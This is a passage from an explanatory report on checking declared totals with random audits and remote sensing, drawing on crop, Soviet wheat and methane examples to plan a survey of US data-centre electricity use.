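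The satellite data come from a map called the Cropland Data Layer, which labels every pixel as a crop or another type of land cover. David Johnson (2017), in *Satellite Remote Sensing Imagery Quality and Timeliness*, compares the map with the interviewers' records for three segments. In the first, the map shows 637 acres of corn and the interviewers recorded 640. The figures are 176 and 190 in the second segment, and 34 and 21 in the third. For each stratum, a group of similar segments, NASS fits a line through many such pairs and uses it in the regression estimator.

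Johnson notes that NASS doesn't just count the corn pixels and multiply by the area of a pixel, though that would be easier. His accuracy figures for the 2014 map of Colorado show why. The map labelled 85.5% of the test pixels correctly. It missed 9% of the corn pixels but wrongly labelled slightly more pixels of other kinds as corn, so a count would have been less than 1% too high. It missed 60% of the sunflower pixels, and far fewer other pixels were wrongly labelled as sunflower. If the test pixels were typical of the state, a count would have put the sunflower area about 44% too low. The regression estimator corrects for this error, which the overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal, but the corrected estimate would be imprecise with few sunflower segments in the sample.

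NASS trains the map on farmers' reports to the Farm Service Agency, which administers farm subsidies. These reports are separate from the June segments, so the map can't overfit the segments.

Counties are harder to estimate because many contain only a few sampled segments. NASS starts from the line for the whole state and shifts it up or down by a fraction of the average residual in the county's own segments. The fraction is 1 if all the segments within a county have the same residual, because a few of them are then enough to determine the county's error exactly. It is 0 if counties don't differ or if the county has fewer than two segments, and the estimate is then purely model-based. A regulator could use the same method to estimate a figure for one AI company with only a handful of sites in the sample. But the estimate would depend partly on the assumption that this company's errors resemble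 everyone else's, which the check is supposed to test.

The ground survey also lets NASS estimate crop acreage in counties where satellite data are missing. In 1975 the agency tried for the first time to map a whole state, Illinois, and could still produce a state total even though two counties had no cloud-free image all season. In 1978 it processed images of all of Iowa in time for the end-of-year acreage figures.

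Johnson doesn't say how much precision the satellite data add to the survey. He lists free data, fine detail and good coverage among the strengths of remote sensing for crop estimates, and "Past utility was oversold" among the weaknesses.

Satellites have not replaced questionnaires in crop statistics. For its June 2026 acreage report, NASS used a survey with a sample of 90,291, in which farm operators report their own plantings (Prillaman, 2026, *Agricultural Statistics Board Briefing*). It estimated 95.3 million acres of corn, with a 90% chance of being within 2.5% of the final figure, based on how far its June estimates were off over the previous 20 years. That margin includes errors that a sampling formula leaves out, such as farmers changing their plans after the interview. A new survey of data centres would have no past estimates from which to calculate such a margin.

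### Soviet wheat without ground access

In the 1970s the United States, as a large grain exporter, wanted early information about harvests abroad. Foreign governments collected figures slowly and sometimes had commercial reasons to delay them. From late 1974 to 1977, NASA, the Department of Agriculture and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration ran the Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment (LACIE) to find out whether satellites and weather reports could supply this information. They aimed to estimate a country's wheat production to within 10% of the true figure, nine times out of ten.

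American interviewers could not walk through Soviet fields, so the LACIE team needed a substitute for the June segments. *An Overview of the Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment* (Erb, 1979) describes how the team sampled segments measuring 5 by 6 nautical miles, about 100 square kilometres each, which together covered 2% to 5% of the area. The Landsat satellites could photograph each segment every 18 days. A trained analyst labelled a small share of the pixels in each segment as wheat or not wheat, judging mainly by how each pixel's colour changed over the season. The analyst also used local weather, past farming practice and a model of how far the wheat should have grown by that date. A computer program then used these labels to classify all 22,932 pixels in the segment.

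To estimate the harvest from the area of wheat, the team predicted tonnes per hectare using regression models that related past yields in each region to monthly temperature and rainfall. It then multiplied area by yield in each region and added up the results.

The analysts' labels took the place of ground measurements. LACIE had no measurements from Soviet fields to compare with its predictions, so it could not correct them and simply scaled up their sum to the whole country. The estimate was therefore model-based, or more precisely hybrid, because the team had satellite data only for a sample of segments. If analysts mistook barley for wheat throughout a region, the procedure would not correct the total or widen its confidence limits.

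Still, LACIE's final estimate of the 1977 Soviet wheat harvest was 91.4 million tonnes, less than 1% below the 92 million tonnes the Soviet government published in January 1978. In August 1977, well before the government released firm information, LACIE had indicated that the spring wheat crop would be poor.

But a close match between two totals can hide large errors. *Crop Forecasting by Satellite*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the experiment's success as mixed. GAO found that the Soviet estimate, apparently from the phase before the 1977 harvest, was close to actual production only because errors in area and yield offset each other. For example, an area 10% too high and a yield 10% too low give a total only 1% too low. If both errors were in the same direction the next year, the total would be about 20% off.

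The Soviet figure was also a declared total, and LACIE's estimate was not fully independent of it. The yield models were fitted to recorded yields, which for the Soviet Union presumably came from official statistics. If officials had exaggerated yields by 10% every year, the models would have reproduced the error and the two totals would still have agreed. The satellite images could have exposed a false crop area, but not a long-standing exaggeration of yields.

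The team knew it needed a better test, so it used the US Great Plains as a "yardstick" region, where reliable state statistics existed and field crews collected data in about a third of the sample segments. According to Erb, the 1977 estimates for the region only marginally met the accuracy goal at harvest. The area estimates were good on average, but the yield estimates tended to be too low. In extreme weather, the yield estimates changed in the right direction but by too little, because the data behind the models included few comparable years.

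Spring wheat was harder to estimate. The team estimated the area of all spring-sown small grains together, then used ratio models to estimate how much of it was wheat. Where farmers alternate narrow strips of crop and bare soil, the team underestimated the area of grain. GAO reports low accuracy for spring wheat in the Great Plains and for Canadian wheat. The team could check for such problems in Kansas or North Dakota but not directly in Soviet fields, so it had to assume that regions with similar farms and weather would produce similar errors.

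### Methane from oil and gas sites

Governments have traditionally estimated methane from oil and gas sites by counting equipment and multiplying by an emission factor, the amount a typical device releases. Like a forest map made without field plots, such an inventory isn't checked against measurements on the ground. If the factors are wrong, the total is wrong too, and counting more devices doesn't fix it.

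Tyner and Johnson (2021), in *Where the Methane Is*, tested the official federal inventory of methane emissions in British Columbia against measurements. They measured methane with an aircraft-mounted lidar instrument and checked its readings by releasing known amounts of gas. They combined the flight data with a ground survey from the year before, in which inspectors had looked for leaks with infrared cameras and counted gas-driven pneumatic devices. The combined data put emissions at 1.6 to 2.2 times the federal estimate.

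The aircraft detected fewer methane sources than the cameras did, but those sources were larger and often of different types. A regulator with only one of the two instruments would have had a misleading picture of where the methane came from.

The lidar misses small sources, so a total that left them out would be too low. Matthew Johnson (2022), who leads this work at Carleton University, accounts for them using the probability of detection, which depends on the size of the source, the wind speed and the height of the aircraft. At 175 metres and a wind speed of 3 metres per second, the lidar has a 50% chance of detecting a source of 1.2 kilograms an hour, according to Johnson. Another commercial sensor, flown at 900 metres, needs a source of 27 kilograms an hour for the same chance, but it scans a path 800 metres wide, compared with 100 metres for the lidar.

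His "hybrid" inventory (unrelated to hybrid inference) adds the missed emissions back. Analysts use ground data to estimate what each unmeasured source should emit, then multiply this by the chance that the aircraft missed it, to avoid counting a source twice. Suppose a site has ten small valves that each emit 0.5 kilograms an hour, and the aircraft detects each one 10% of the time. The expected missed emissions are then 10 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 4.5 kilograms an hour. The analysts average these amounts over the sites, multiply by the number of sites in the province and add the result to the measured emissions.

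The estimate for small sources still depends on emission factors, so an error in those factors would remain in the total. Such an error matters less than before because the aircraft measures the large sources directly. The total would still omit any type of source that is too small for the aircraft to detect and absent from the ground data.

The researchers also needed a list of sites. Foresters can start from a map of the land, but these researchers had to work out which facilities were active before they could plan the flights. *Creating Measurement-Based Oil and Gas Sector Methane Inventories using Source-Resolved Aerial Surveys*, by Johnson, Conrad and Tyner, describes this as the first step in the survey design. Johnson reports that in 2021 they surveyed about 8,200 sites across four provinces.

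The atmospheric measurements therefore helped mainly by reducing bias, which a comparison of standard errors would miss. An inventory based on emission factors can be very precise and still count only half the methane. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to checking a declared total, and the check changed the total. Canada brought measurement-based estimates into its national inventory in 2024, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Technical overview of changes to British Columbia's oil and gas methane emissions*. Good atmospheric measurements go back only to 2020, but international rules require a consistent series, so the ministry used facility counts and production data to extend the new estimates back to 1990. The figures for those 30 years are modelled on the assumption that older sites leaked in much the same way as recent ones.

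### Why some of these estimates are more reliable than others

Access to the ground made the largest difference. Foresters in Alaska and interviewers in Iowa can visit any unit that the sample design selects, so a poor map makes their estimates less precise but doesn't bias the total. The LACIE team had better satellite coverage of Soviet wheat than the Forest Service has lidar coverage of Alaska, relative to what each needed, but could not find out how wrong its labels were. Its final figure may have been excellent, but the team could not have distinguished it from a bad one until the Soviet government published its own figure.

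A complete sampling frame, the list of units that can be selected, is easy to build when the units are pieces of land, because a map of Alaska includes every forest plot. Oil wells are sampled from a register, which can omit some of them, and an unlisted site has no chance of selection. If unlisted sites emit 10% of a province's methane, the estimate will be 10% too low even if inspectors measure every listed site perfectly. Data centres would also be sampled from lists, and because those lists are new, they may omit sites too.

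The sensor should respond to the quantity itself, or to something closely tied to it. Methane absorbs the lidar's light, and tall trees contain more wood than short ones. Monthly rainfall is much more weakly related to tonnes of wheat, and the relationship fails in unusual years, when people most want the estimate. The same instrument can also be good for one quantity and poor for another, as with biomass and forest area in Alaska or corn and sunflowers in Colorado. A high correlation between sensor readings and a data centre's floor area would therefore not be evidence of a high correlation with its electricity use.

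Finally, a planned visit doesn't change how trees grow. Farmers could give an interviewer false answers, but they have little to gain, and the interviewer can see the field. A gas site operator has more at stake, and if it knows when the aircraft will pass, it can repair a leak the week before or postpone venting a tank until the week after. The measurement would be correct for that day but would underestimate the year's emissions, and neither a larger sample nor a better sensor would fix that. A data centre operator is in much the same position, except that it can change its load within minutes.

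## How well do satellite images predict a data centre's electricity use, and does the relation last?

Analysts can estimate how much power a data centre could use by counting the cooling machines visible in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, and most large AI data centres have rows of fans or cooling towers outdoors to remove it. For large AI sites, most estimates fall within about 40% of the true capacity. The estimates are a much weaker guide to how much electricity a site used over a year, and the number of megawatts per fan changes as operators adopt new chips and cooling systems.

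### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the most detailed public method. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of large AI data centres, finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. It recognises them by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation for the grid connection. To count cooling fans, its analysts need images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, which show when a roof goes on but not the fans on it.

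The analysts then identify the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration unit, usually a long box with many small fans on top. A cooling tower has a few large fans and cools water by evaporating some of it. Dry-cooling arrays can also have large fans, but these blow air over sealed pipes and no water evaporates. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The models predict a unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas turn that capacity into electrical power:

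IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead, a number slightly above 1, allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. Peak PUE is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity, while ordinary PUE is the same ratio for energy used over a period such as a year. The peak is usually higher than the yearly average because cooling takes the most power on hot days. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and 1.4 for everyone else. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09.

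At one building of Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies a capacity of about 211.7 MW. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

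That agreement doesn't extend to electricity. Assuming, for illustration, a cooling overhead of 1.1, 210.5 MW of cooling would support about 191 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, lists the IT power of each building as 79 MW, so a checker using this formula would get more than twice Epoch AI's own figure. The entry doesn't explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for denser servers.

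### How close the estimates come

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were almost exactly right in both. In other cases, it compared its model's predictions with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of those values. Larger errors are possible, because product specifications show that a unit's capacity can be as much as twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how an operator runs it. Epoch AI's further analysis suggested that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value, which for an estimate of 100 MW means between 71 and 140 MW.

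The range of 77% to 118% probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. Any reference value based on a chip count is also an estimate rather than a meter reading.

Colossus 2, a data centre xAI built in Memphis, offers a fairer test. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers there by 22 August 2025 and estimated their cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records 121 in an image from 8 September and the same 200 MW. SpaceX, which now owns the chips, later said in a stock-market filing that the first cluster had about 210 MW of "compute power".

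The size of the error depends on what SpaceX meant by this term. If it meant all the IT equipment, the cooling estimate was 5% too low. Epoch AI thinks it meant only the AI servers. It therefore adds 14% for other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW and makes the estimate 16% too low. By June 2026, the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power, and the filing's figures implied at least 830 MW for the servers, or 946 MW with the other equipment. This later comparison is weaker evidence because the analysts had the filing by then and could look for a match.

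In January 2026, images of the same site contradicted Elon Musk's description of Colossus 2 as a 1-gigawatt (1,000 MW) facility. Epoch AI found only 350 MW of cooling capacity, which was too little to run the site's advertised 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The declared figure was nearly three times the estimate, well outside the model's usual error, but the same images could not have revealed a 20% overstatement.

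Estimates from images alone can be very wide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis. The site's published expected capacity was 300 MW, so the range runs from a third below that figure to two-thirds above it.

Other evidence can narrow the range. The local utility had labelled one of the Colossus substations as 150 MW on a satellite image. A third substation of about the same size suggested another 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement. For a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six sources on power capacity, including chip numbers and cooling equipment. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing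 the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced the database, says the group could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". This seems fair for sites where permits and chip counts back up the images, but not for sites with images alone.

Most of the evidence comes from the largest sites. Epoch AI's database, which covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, prioritises big AI facilities. A list that includes sites as small as 1 MW, like the EIA's, would cover many server halls in ordinary commercial buildings, which may have no distinctive equipment to count. For these sites, floor area might work as well as equipment counts. The predictions would have large percentage errors, but each small site adds little to the national total.

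Cost also limits how many sites a checker can photograph. The Federation of American Scientists puts recent high-resolution images at hundreds to several thousand dollars each. At $1,000 an image, one image of each of 1,400 sites would cost $1.4 million, and monthly images would cost about $17 million a year. A checker could save money by buying frequent images only of the largest sites.

### Capacity is not consumption

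A count of cooling units measures what a site could use. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) defines a facility's power capacity as the largest load that its electrical equipment can deliver. Utilisation is the average fraction of that capacity which the site draws over the year. (For chips, the same word meant the share of their top speed that they deliver.) The year's electricity is therefore

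annual energy = capacity × utilisation × 8,760 hours

A 100 MW site would use 438,000 MWh a year at 50% utilisation and about 701,000 MWh at 80%, but could look the same from above in both cases. At 50%, the building might be half full of servers, or full of servers that are idle half the time. Analysts can count the fans on a cooling tower but, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, can't determine how fast they are turning.

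Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made a similar objection in late 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number and type of chips and their power consumption are hard to determine from them. The federation replies that images can still independently verify construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity. This is a good defence of satellite images, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty of estimating consumption, and the federation itself describes Epoch AI's figures as approximations of capacity.

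Satellite images are most useful for setting an upper limit on a declared electricity total. A site can't use much more power than its cooling can handle, and a building without a roof uses almost none. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken on 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations. What looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If an operator declared a year's consumption for a site in that state, a checker could reject the figure without visiting.

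Below the limit, the checker has to predict utilisation from something else, such as the type of operator or the age of the site, which adds to the error. If errors in capacity follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, estimates that are within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases have a typical error of about 26%. If utilisation also varied between sites by 20% in ways the checker couldn't predict, the combined error would be √(0.26² + 0.20²), or about 33%. The 20% is an assumption, because measuring it would take meter readings from many sites.

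### What thermal images add

A data centre's heat output depends on the electricity it is using at that moment, so it could in principle reveal utilisation, but a thermal camera measures only surface temperature. Roof temperature also depends on sunshine and wind. A cooling tower can remove a lot of heat without becoming very hot, because much of the heat leaves in water vapour.

The strongest claims come from SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises that these images can show when a data centre starts operating and which of its substations and cooling units are under load. Its example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu most likely took in 2023, before its first satellite failed, according to the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest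 US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu does not compare the image with the mine's electricity use or give a margin of error. It launched a replacement satellite in March 2026, but the first images, presented in *First light, real insight*, cover three energy sites and no data centres.

Public satellites have coarser thermal cameras. Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway show a thermal image of a data centre in Atlanta in a 2025 poster for HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team. The image comes from Landsat 8, which has a thermal resolution of 100 metres, and the building is visibly warmer than its surroundings. They leave the study of changes over time to future work, though a checker would need it to detect a change in load.

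In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of sites using satellite temperature data on a 500-metre grid. They compared the land surface temperature when each data centre began operating with the average over the previous five years. The surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average, with increases from 0.3 to 9.1 °C at individual sites. They also measured an increase of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away.

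Server heat probably doesn't explain all of this warming. If a 100 MW site spread its heat evenly over a circle 4.5 kilometres in radius, it would add about 1.6 watts per square metre, around 1% of what the ground typically absorbs from the sun. Some of the warming probably comes from construction, since roofs and asphalt get hotter than the fields they replace, even when the servers are off. Marinoni and colleagues didn't compare the temperatures with metered power, so a checker can't use their results to convert degrees into megawatts.

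No peer-reviewed study appears to have tested thermal images against data-centre meters. The closest evidence comes from power stations. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024) used images of water vapour plumes from three satellite systems. Its models, trained on output records from the United States, Europe and Australia, estimated each station's output as a share of its capacity at the moment of each image, then combined the images into an average for the previous 30 days. Across 236 power stations in 17 countries, the typical error in annual generation was 1.75 terawatt-hours, equivalent to 200 MW running all year.

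The method worked much better in some places than others. The peer-reviewed version of *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* reports two tests of the single-image models on outside data, each with eight combinations of model and satellite. In one test, the average errors were between −0.04 and +0.03 on a scale where 1 is full output. In the other, they were between −0.30 and −0.41, so a station running at 80% of full output would have appeared, on average, to run at about 40% to 50%. More images would not have fixed this, because all eight combinations underestimated output.

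Some causes of error would also affect data centres. The satellites pass over at around 11 in the morning, so the models miss what a power station does at night. A data centre that trains AI models may run steadily day and night, while one that answers users' questions may be busier in the daytime, so the same morning image could correspond to different daily totals. Vapour plumes also fade in hot, dry weather. The researchers discarded images taken above 14 °C if the air was too dry, and all images taken above 32 °C.

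### Why the number of megawatts per fan changes

Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. Its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. They realised something was wrong because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. They might never have found a 30% error, because it would have looked plausible.

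The standard Amazon Web Services data centre has no obvious fans outside to count in satellite images, but it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI leaves this design out of its cooling model and expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power. A national survey would have to include such sites, but it could roughly estimate their electricity use from floor area and use the audits to correct those estimates.

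Cooling can also change at a site that is already running. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that xAI was removing chillers and adding cooling towers in September 2025. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW, then raised it back to 340 MW in November, when it expected a third substation to be supplying the building. By February 2026, only the towers were left, so a checker still relying on a chiller count from August would have been counting equipment that had been removed.

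New chips change the relation between a site's fans and its electricity use, even when the fans look the same. Air can no longer cool the densest racks of AI servers, so operators run liquid through them, and newer chips tolerate warmer liquid. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, note that Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips can take water at up to 45 °C. The heat that a dry cooler's fans can remove is roughly proportional to the difference in temperature between the liquid and the outdoor air. On a 35 °C day, raising the temperature of the liquid entering the cooler from 45 to 55 °C would double that difference from 10 to 20 degrees. The same fans could then cool nearly twice as many servers, and a model fitted to older equipment would underestimate the site's electricity use.

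Warmer liquid also reduces the need for chillers. Zhang and colleagues simulated cooling in 57 cities across 19 climate zones to see when outdoor air alone would be enough. With evaporative cooling, liquid at 33 °C needed no chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone. Dry cooling needed 49 °C to do the same everywhere, but 45 °C was enough on 77% of the world's land. Chillers are among the easiest units to identify and count in satellite images, but new sites in most climates may soon need few of them.

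Liquid cooling also changes the second formula. In the simulations, it used 25% to 56% less cooling energy than air cooling at typical temperatures, depending on the climate and the type of system. Zhang and colleagues put the best achievable PUE at 1.07 to 1.08 for today's liquid-cooled systems and 1.03 to 1.04 for emerging designs. These are averages for well-run sites, but the peak should be close to the average at sites that never need chillers. Assuming a peak PUE of 1.2 for a site whose true value is 1.04 would overstate its total power by 15%. This error could partly cancel the underestimate of megawatts per fan, as the errors in area and yield did in the estimate of Soviet wheat.

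An operator could raise the coolant temperature and report a lower PUE while using more electricity, because servers draw more power when their coolant is warmer. Zhang and colleagues found that the temperature with the lowest PUE was not always the one with the lowest total energy use.

Engineers size cooling for hot days, so a site in Arizona needs more dry coolers per megawatt than an identical one in Norway. A checker should therefore include local temperature among the auxiliary data. Even then, a relation fitted in one region may not hold in another. A prediction model in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* performed worse in regions left out of the fitting than a simple split of the data had suggested.

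On-site generation is less of a problem for cooling counts, because servers give off the same heat whether their electricity comes from the grid or a gas turbine. A checker can therefore use the count to detect electricity that is missing from a utility's sales figures. Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026, according to the data firm Cleanview. It ran on an estimated 59 turbines across the state line in Mississippi, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. A checker who looked only for substations would have missed this supply. Adding up the turbines' capacity would have overestimated consumption, since Epoch AI calculated that they could support about 900 MW of IT power. Turbines beside a data hall could also make it look much busier than it is in thermal images, because a gas turbine usually releases more energy as heat than it produces as electricity.

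### What a changing relation does to the total

These changes need not bias a national total if inspectors audit a new random sample each year, because the difference estimator then corrects for the drift. In an invented country, a satellite model predicts an average load of 10 MW per site, with a spread of 10 MW between sites. At first the predictions are right on average, with a typical error of 33% at each site. Inspectors audit a random sample of 100 sites.

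Then the operators switch to warmer coolant, and the true load averages 12 MW, 20% more than the model predicts. A checker who reuses last year's audits still gets about 10 MW, which is 17% too low. The standard error is still 0.47 MW because it also comes from last year's residuals, so the 95% interval runs from about 9.1 to 10.9 MW. This interval excludes the true average, and nothing in the checker's results indicates a problem.

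With 100 new audits, the average residual is about +2 MW, and the estimate is right on average. Its standard error is larger because the true loads are higher, which makes errors of 33% larger in megawatts, and because a 20% shortfall is more megawatts at sites with higher predicted loads. The shortfall is 10 MW at a predicted load of 50 MW and 0.2 MW at 1 MW.

| Situation | True average load | Average estimate | Calculated standard error |
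|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 MW | 10 MW | 0.47 MW |
| All sites 20% above prediction, old audits reused | 12 MW | 10 MW | 0.47 MW |
| All sites 20% above prediction, new audits | 12 MW | 12 MW | 0.59 MW |
| Half the sites 40% above prediction, new audits | 12 MW | 12 MW | 0.67 MW |

These figures leave out the finite-population correction. In the third row, the standard error would be about 1.3 MW without satellite data, so even an outdated model more than halves it, to 0.59 MW. Refitting the model's slope to the new audits would lower the standard error to 0.56 MW.

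In the last row, only half the operators have changed their cooling. The national estimate is still right on average, but the overall correction of +2 MW per site would be wrong for individual companies, as in the Minnesota counties.

The audits and the images also have to cover the same period. Epoch AI's estimate of the IT power at Colossus 2 rose from 239 MW in October 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026. If a checker compared an October image with a meter reading from the following June, most of the difference between predicted and metered power would come from construction between those dates.

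Correcting predictions only at the sites inspectors visited biases the estimated total. Suppose a visit reveals that the analysts mistook dry coolers for cooling towers, as they did at Fairwater. If they fix that site's prediction before calculating its residual, the residual becomes small, but the same mistake remains at every similar site that nobody visited. The average residual then no longer represents those sites. The analysts can avoid this by keeping the original predictions for this year's estimate and using what they learned to improve next year's model. They can also apply a new rule to every site on the list, as long as they account for having learned it from the sample.

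An operator may also try to mislead the analysts. It could make cooling equipment harder to recognise from above, or install more than it needs so that the site looks larger. Hiding the heat is harder, because all of it has to leave the site somehow. For the national total, a disguised site is like any other site with a large residual, and a random sample includes such sites in the right proportion on average. The operator gains nothing from the disguise if inspectors can enter any sampled site and read its true load. Without audits, any hidden load would be missing from the total.

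## How would the method be applied to data-centre electricity?

No published estimate of US data-centre electricity appears to use a random sample of metered sites. Researchers estimate the national total from server sales or lists of buildings, and both methods depend on assumptions about how heavily the equipment is used. Such a survey would need fewer assumptions, and EIA already runs surveys that include most of its components.

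### How researchers estimate the total now

In the best-known estimate, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts US data centres' electricity use in 2024 at 192 TWh, or 4.7% of the country's total. The researchers start from market-research figures for the number of servers and AI chips shipped each year and estimate how many are still running, assuming that AI chips last five years. They multiply the number of servers of each type by that type's estimated average power, add storage and network equipment, and multiply the result by a modelled PUE.

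The shipment figures are weak. Makers of custom AI chips rarely say how many they ship, so market analysts estimate the revenue from chip sales and divide it by an average price. The analysts' count of custom chips is global, but Smith and colleagues assume all of them are installed in the United States because they have no data on how many went abroad. The reported number of GPUs (the most common AI chips) shipped in 2023 and 2024 has since been revised down. This is one of the main reasons the new report's estimates for earlier years are slightly lower than those in the previous edition, which is the source of the 176 TWh often quoted for 2023.

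Assumptions about how servers are used matter just as much. The report's central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh. If servers that answer users' questions run at 30% utilisation instead of 20%, and draw 30% of their rated power when idle instead of 20%, the forecast rises to 782 TWh. The full range for 2030, 521 to 843 TWh, combines the most extreme values of every assumption. It is not a confidence interval, and the probability that it contains the true figure is unknown.

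For *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led team started instead from a list of 675 hyperscale data centres, acquired from the commercial data provider Baxtel, and kept the 403 whose floor area it could establish. The list gave a power capacity for 397 of these, and the team estimated the other six with a model. The average capacity was 39.9 MW. If the sites drew an average of 58% of their capacity over the year, they used 403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58, or about 82 TWh.

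The 58% utilisation figure is an assumption that the team has revised. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues assumed 66.3% in an earlier version, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, which reported 93.66 TWh for the same 403 sites. They calculated that figure for servers, assuming that these run at full power 48.8% of the time and at 34.2% of full power the rest of the time (0.488 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663). They later decided that it was probably too high for a whole building, because engineers size a building's power supply for the hottest days and leave room for more servers. The total fell by 13%, with no new sites or meter readings. The later version, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, gives a range of 68 to 99 TWh for utilisation between 48% and 70%.

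The estimated carbon emissions changed even more, falling from over 52 million tonnes in the earlier version to 45 million in the later one. According to Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026), the emissions estimate in the published paper is 26 million tonnes, while the electricity estimate is still 82 TWh.

The 82 TWh leaves out smaller data centres and the 272 hyperscale sites that the team could not verify, so it is not a national total. Fortune points out that the team's 142 sites in Virginia account for about 15% of the state's electricity sales, whereas Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, estimated that data centres bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The two percentages have different denominators, but the missing sites probably explain part of the gap. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial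 Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, estimated that 2,132 data centres of all kinds used more than 4% of US electricity.

That is close to the Berkeley figure, but the methods share some inputs, such as the 66.3% from Berkeley Lab's server data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. EIA's voluntary 2026 pilots don't provide a random sample. If a company with twenty sites chooses which one to report, nobody knows each site's chance of selection, so the answers can't be scaled up to a national total.

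### Designing the survey

EIA has drawn random samples of buildings for decades. According to its *2018 CBECS Supporting Statement A* (2019), the Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey (CBECS) uses a national probability sample drawn in several stages, with a second questionnaire for the sampled buildings' energy suppliers. In the 2018 round, EIA also ran a pilot with 50 data-centre buildings to see whether it could publish separate figures for them. It concluded that it would need a high-quality sampling frame and the industry's cooperation, according to its *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021).

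The designers first have to choose what counts as one unit. The campus is more practical than the single building, because ten hyperscale buildings may share one grid connection, and an inspector could then read only the meter for the whole campus. EIA's proposed form also treats the campus as one facility. However, campuses differ far more in size than single buildings do, which makes a sample less precise. In the Harvard-led data, which match each site to one building, the median capacity is 36 MW and the mean 39.9 MW, so hyperscale buildings are fairly similar in size.

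The survey has to cover the same year as the declarations. A site that opened in October contributes three months of electricity, and one that closed in March still belongs on the list. Utilities often bill from mid-month to mid-month, so inspectors would have to split the first and last bills.

The sampling frame could naturally start with the 1,400 facilities that EIA expects to survey. The agency could compare them with building permits, commercial lists, satellite images and the register of customers of 50 MW or more. The Harvard-led team lost 40% of its sites at this stage, partly because some addresses pointed to the wrong building on a campus and some images were too old to show new construction. Researchers can leave such sites out and say so, but a survey has to find them. Duplicates also matter because a campus listed under both its owner and its tenant has two chances of being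 selected.

The designers then divide the list by size. Inspectors audit every site in the group of largest sites, called the take-all stratum, and a random sample of the rest. Operators should file their declarations before the sample is drawn. If they knew which sites inspectors would visit, they could prepare those returns more carefully than the others, and the audited residuals would no longer represent the rest of the list.

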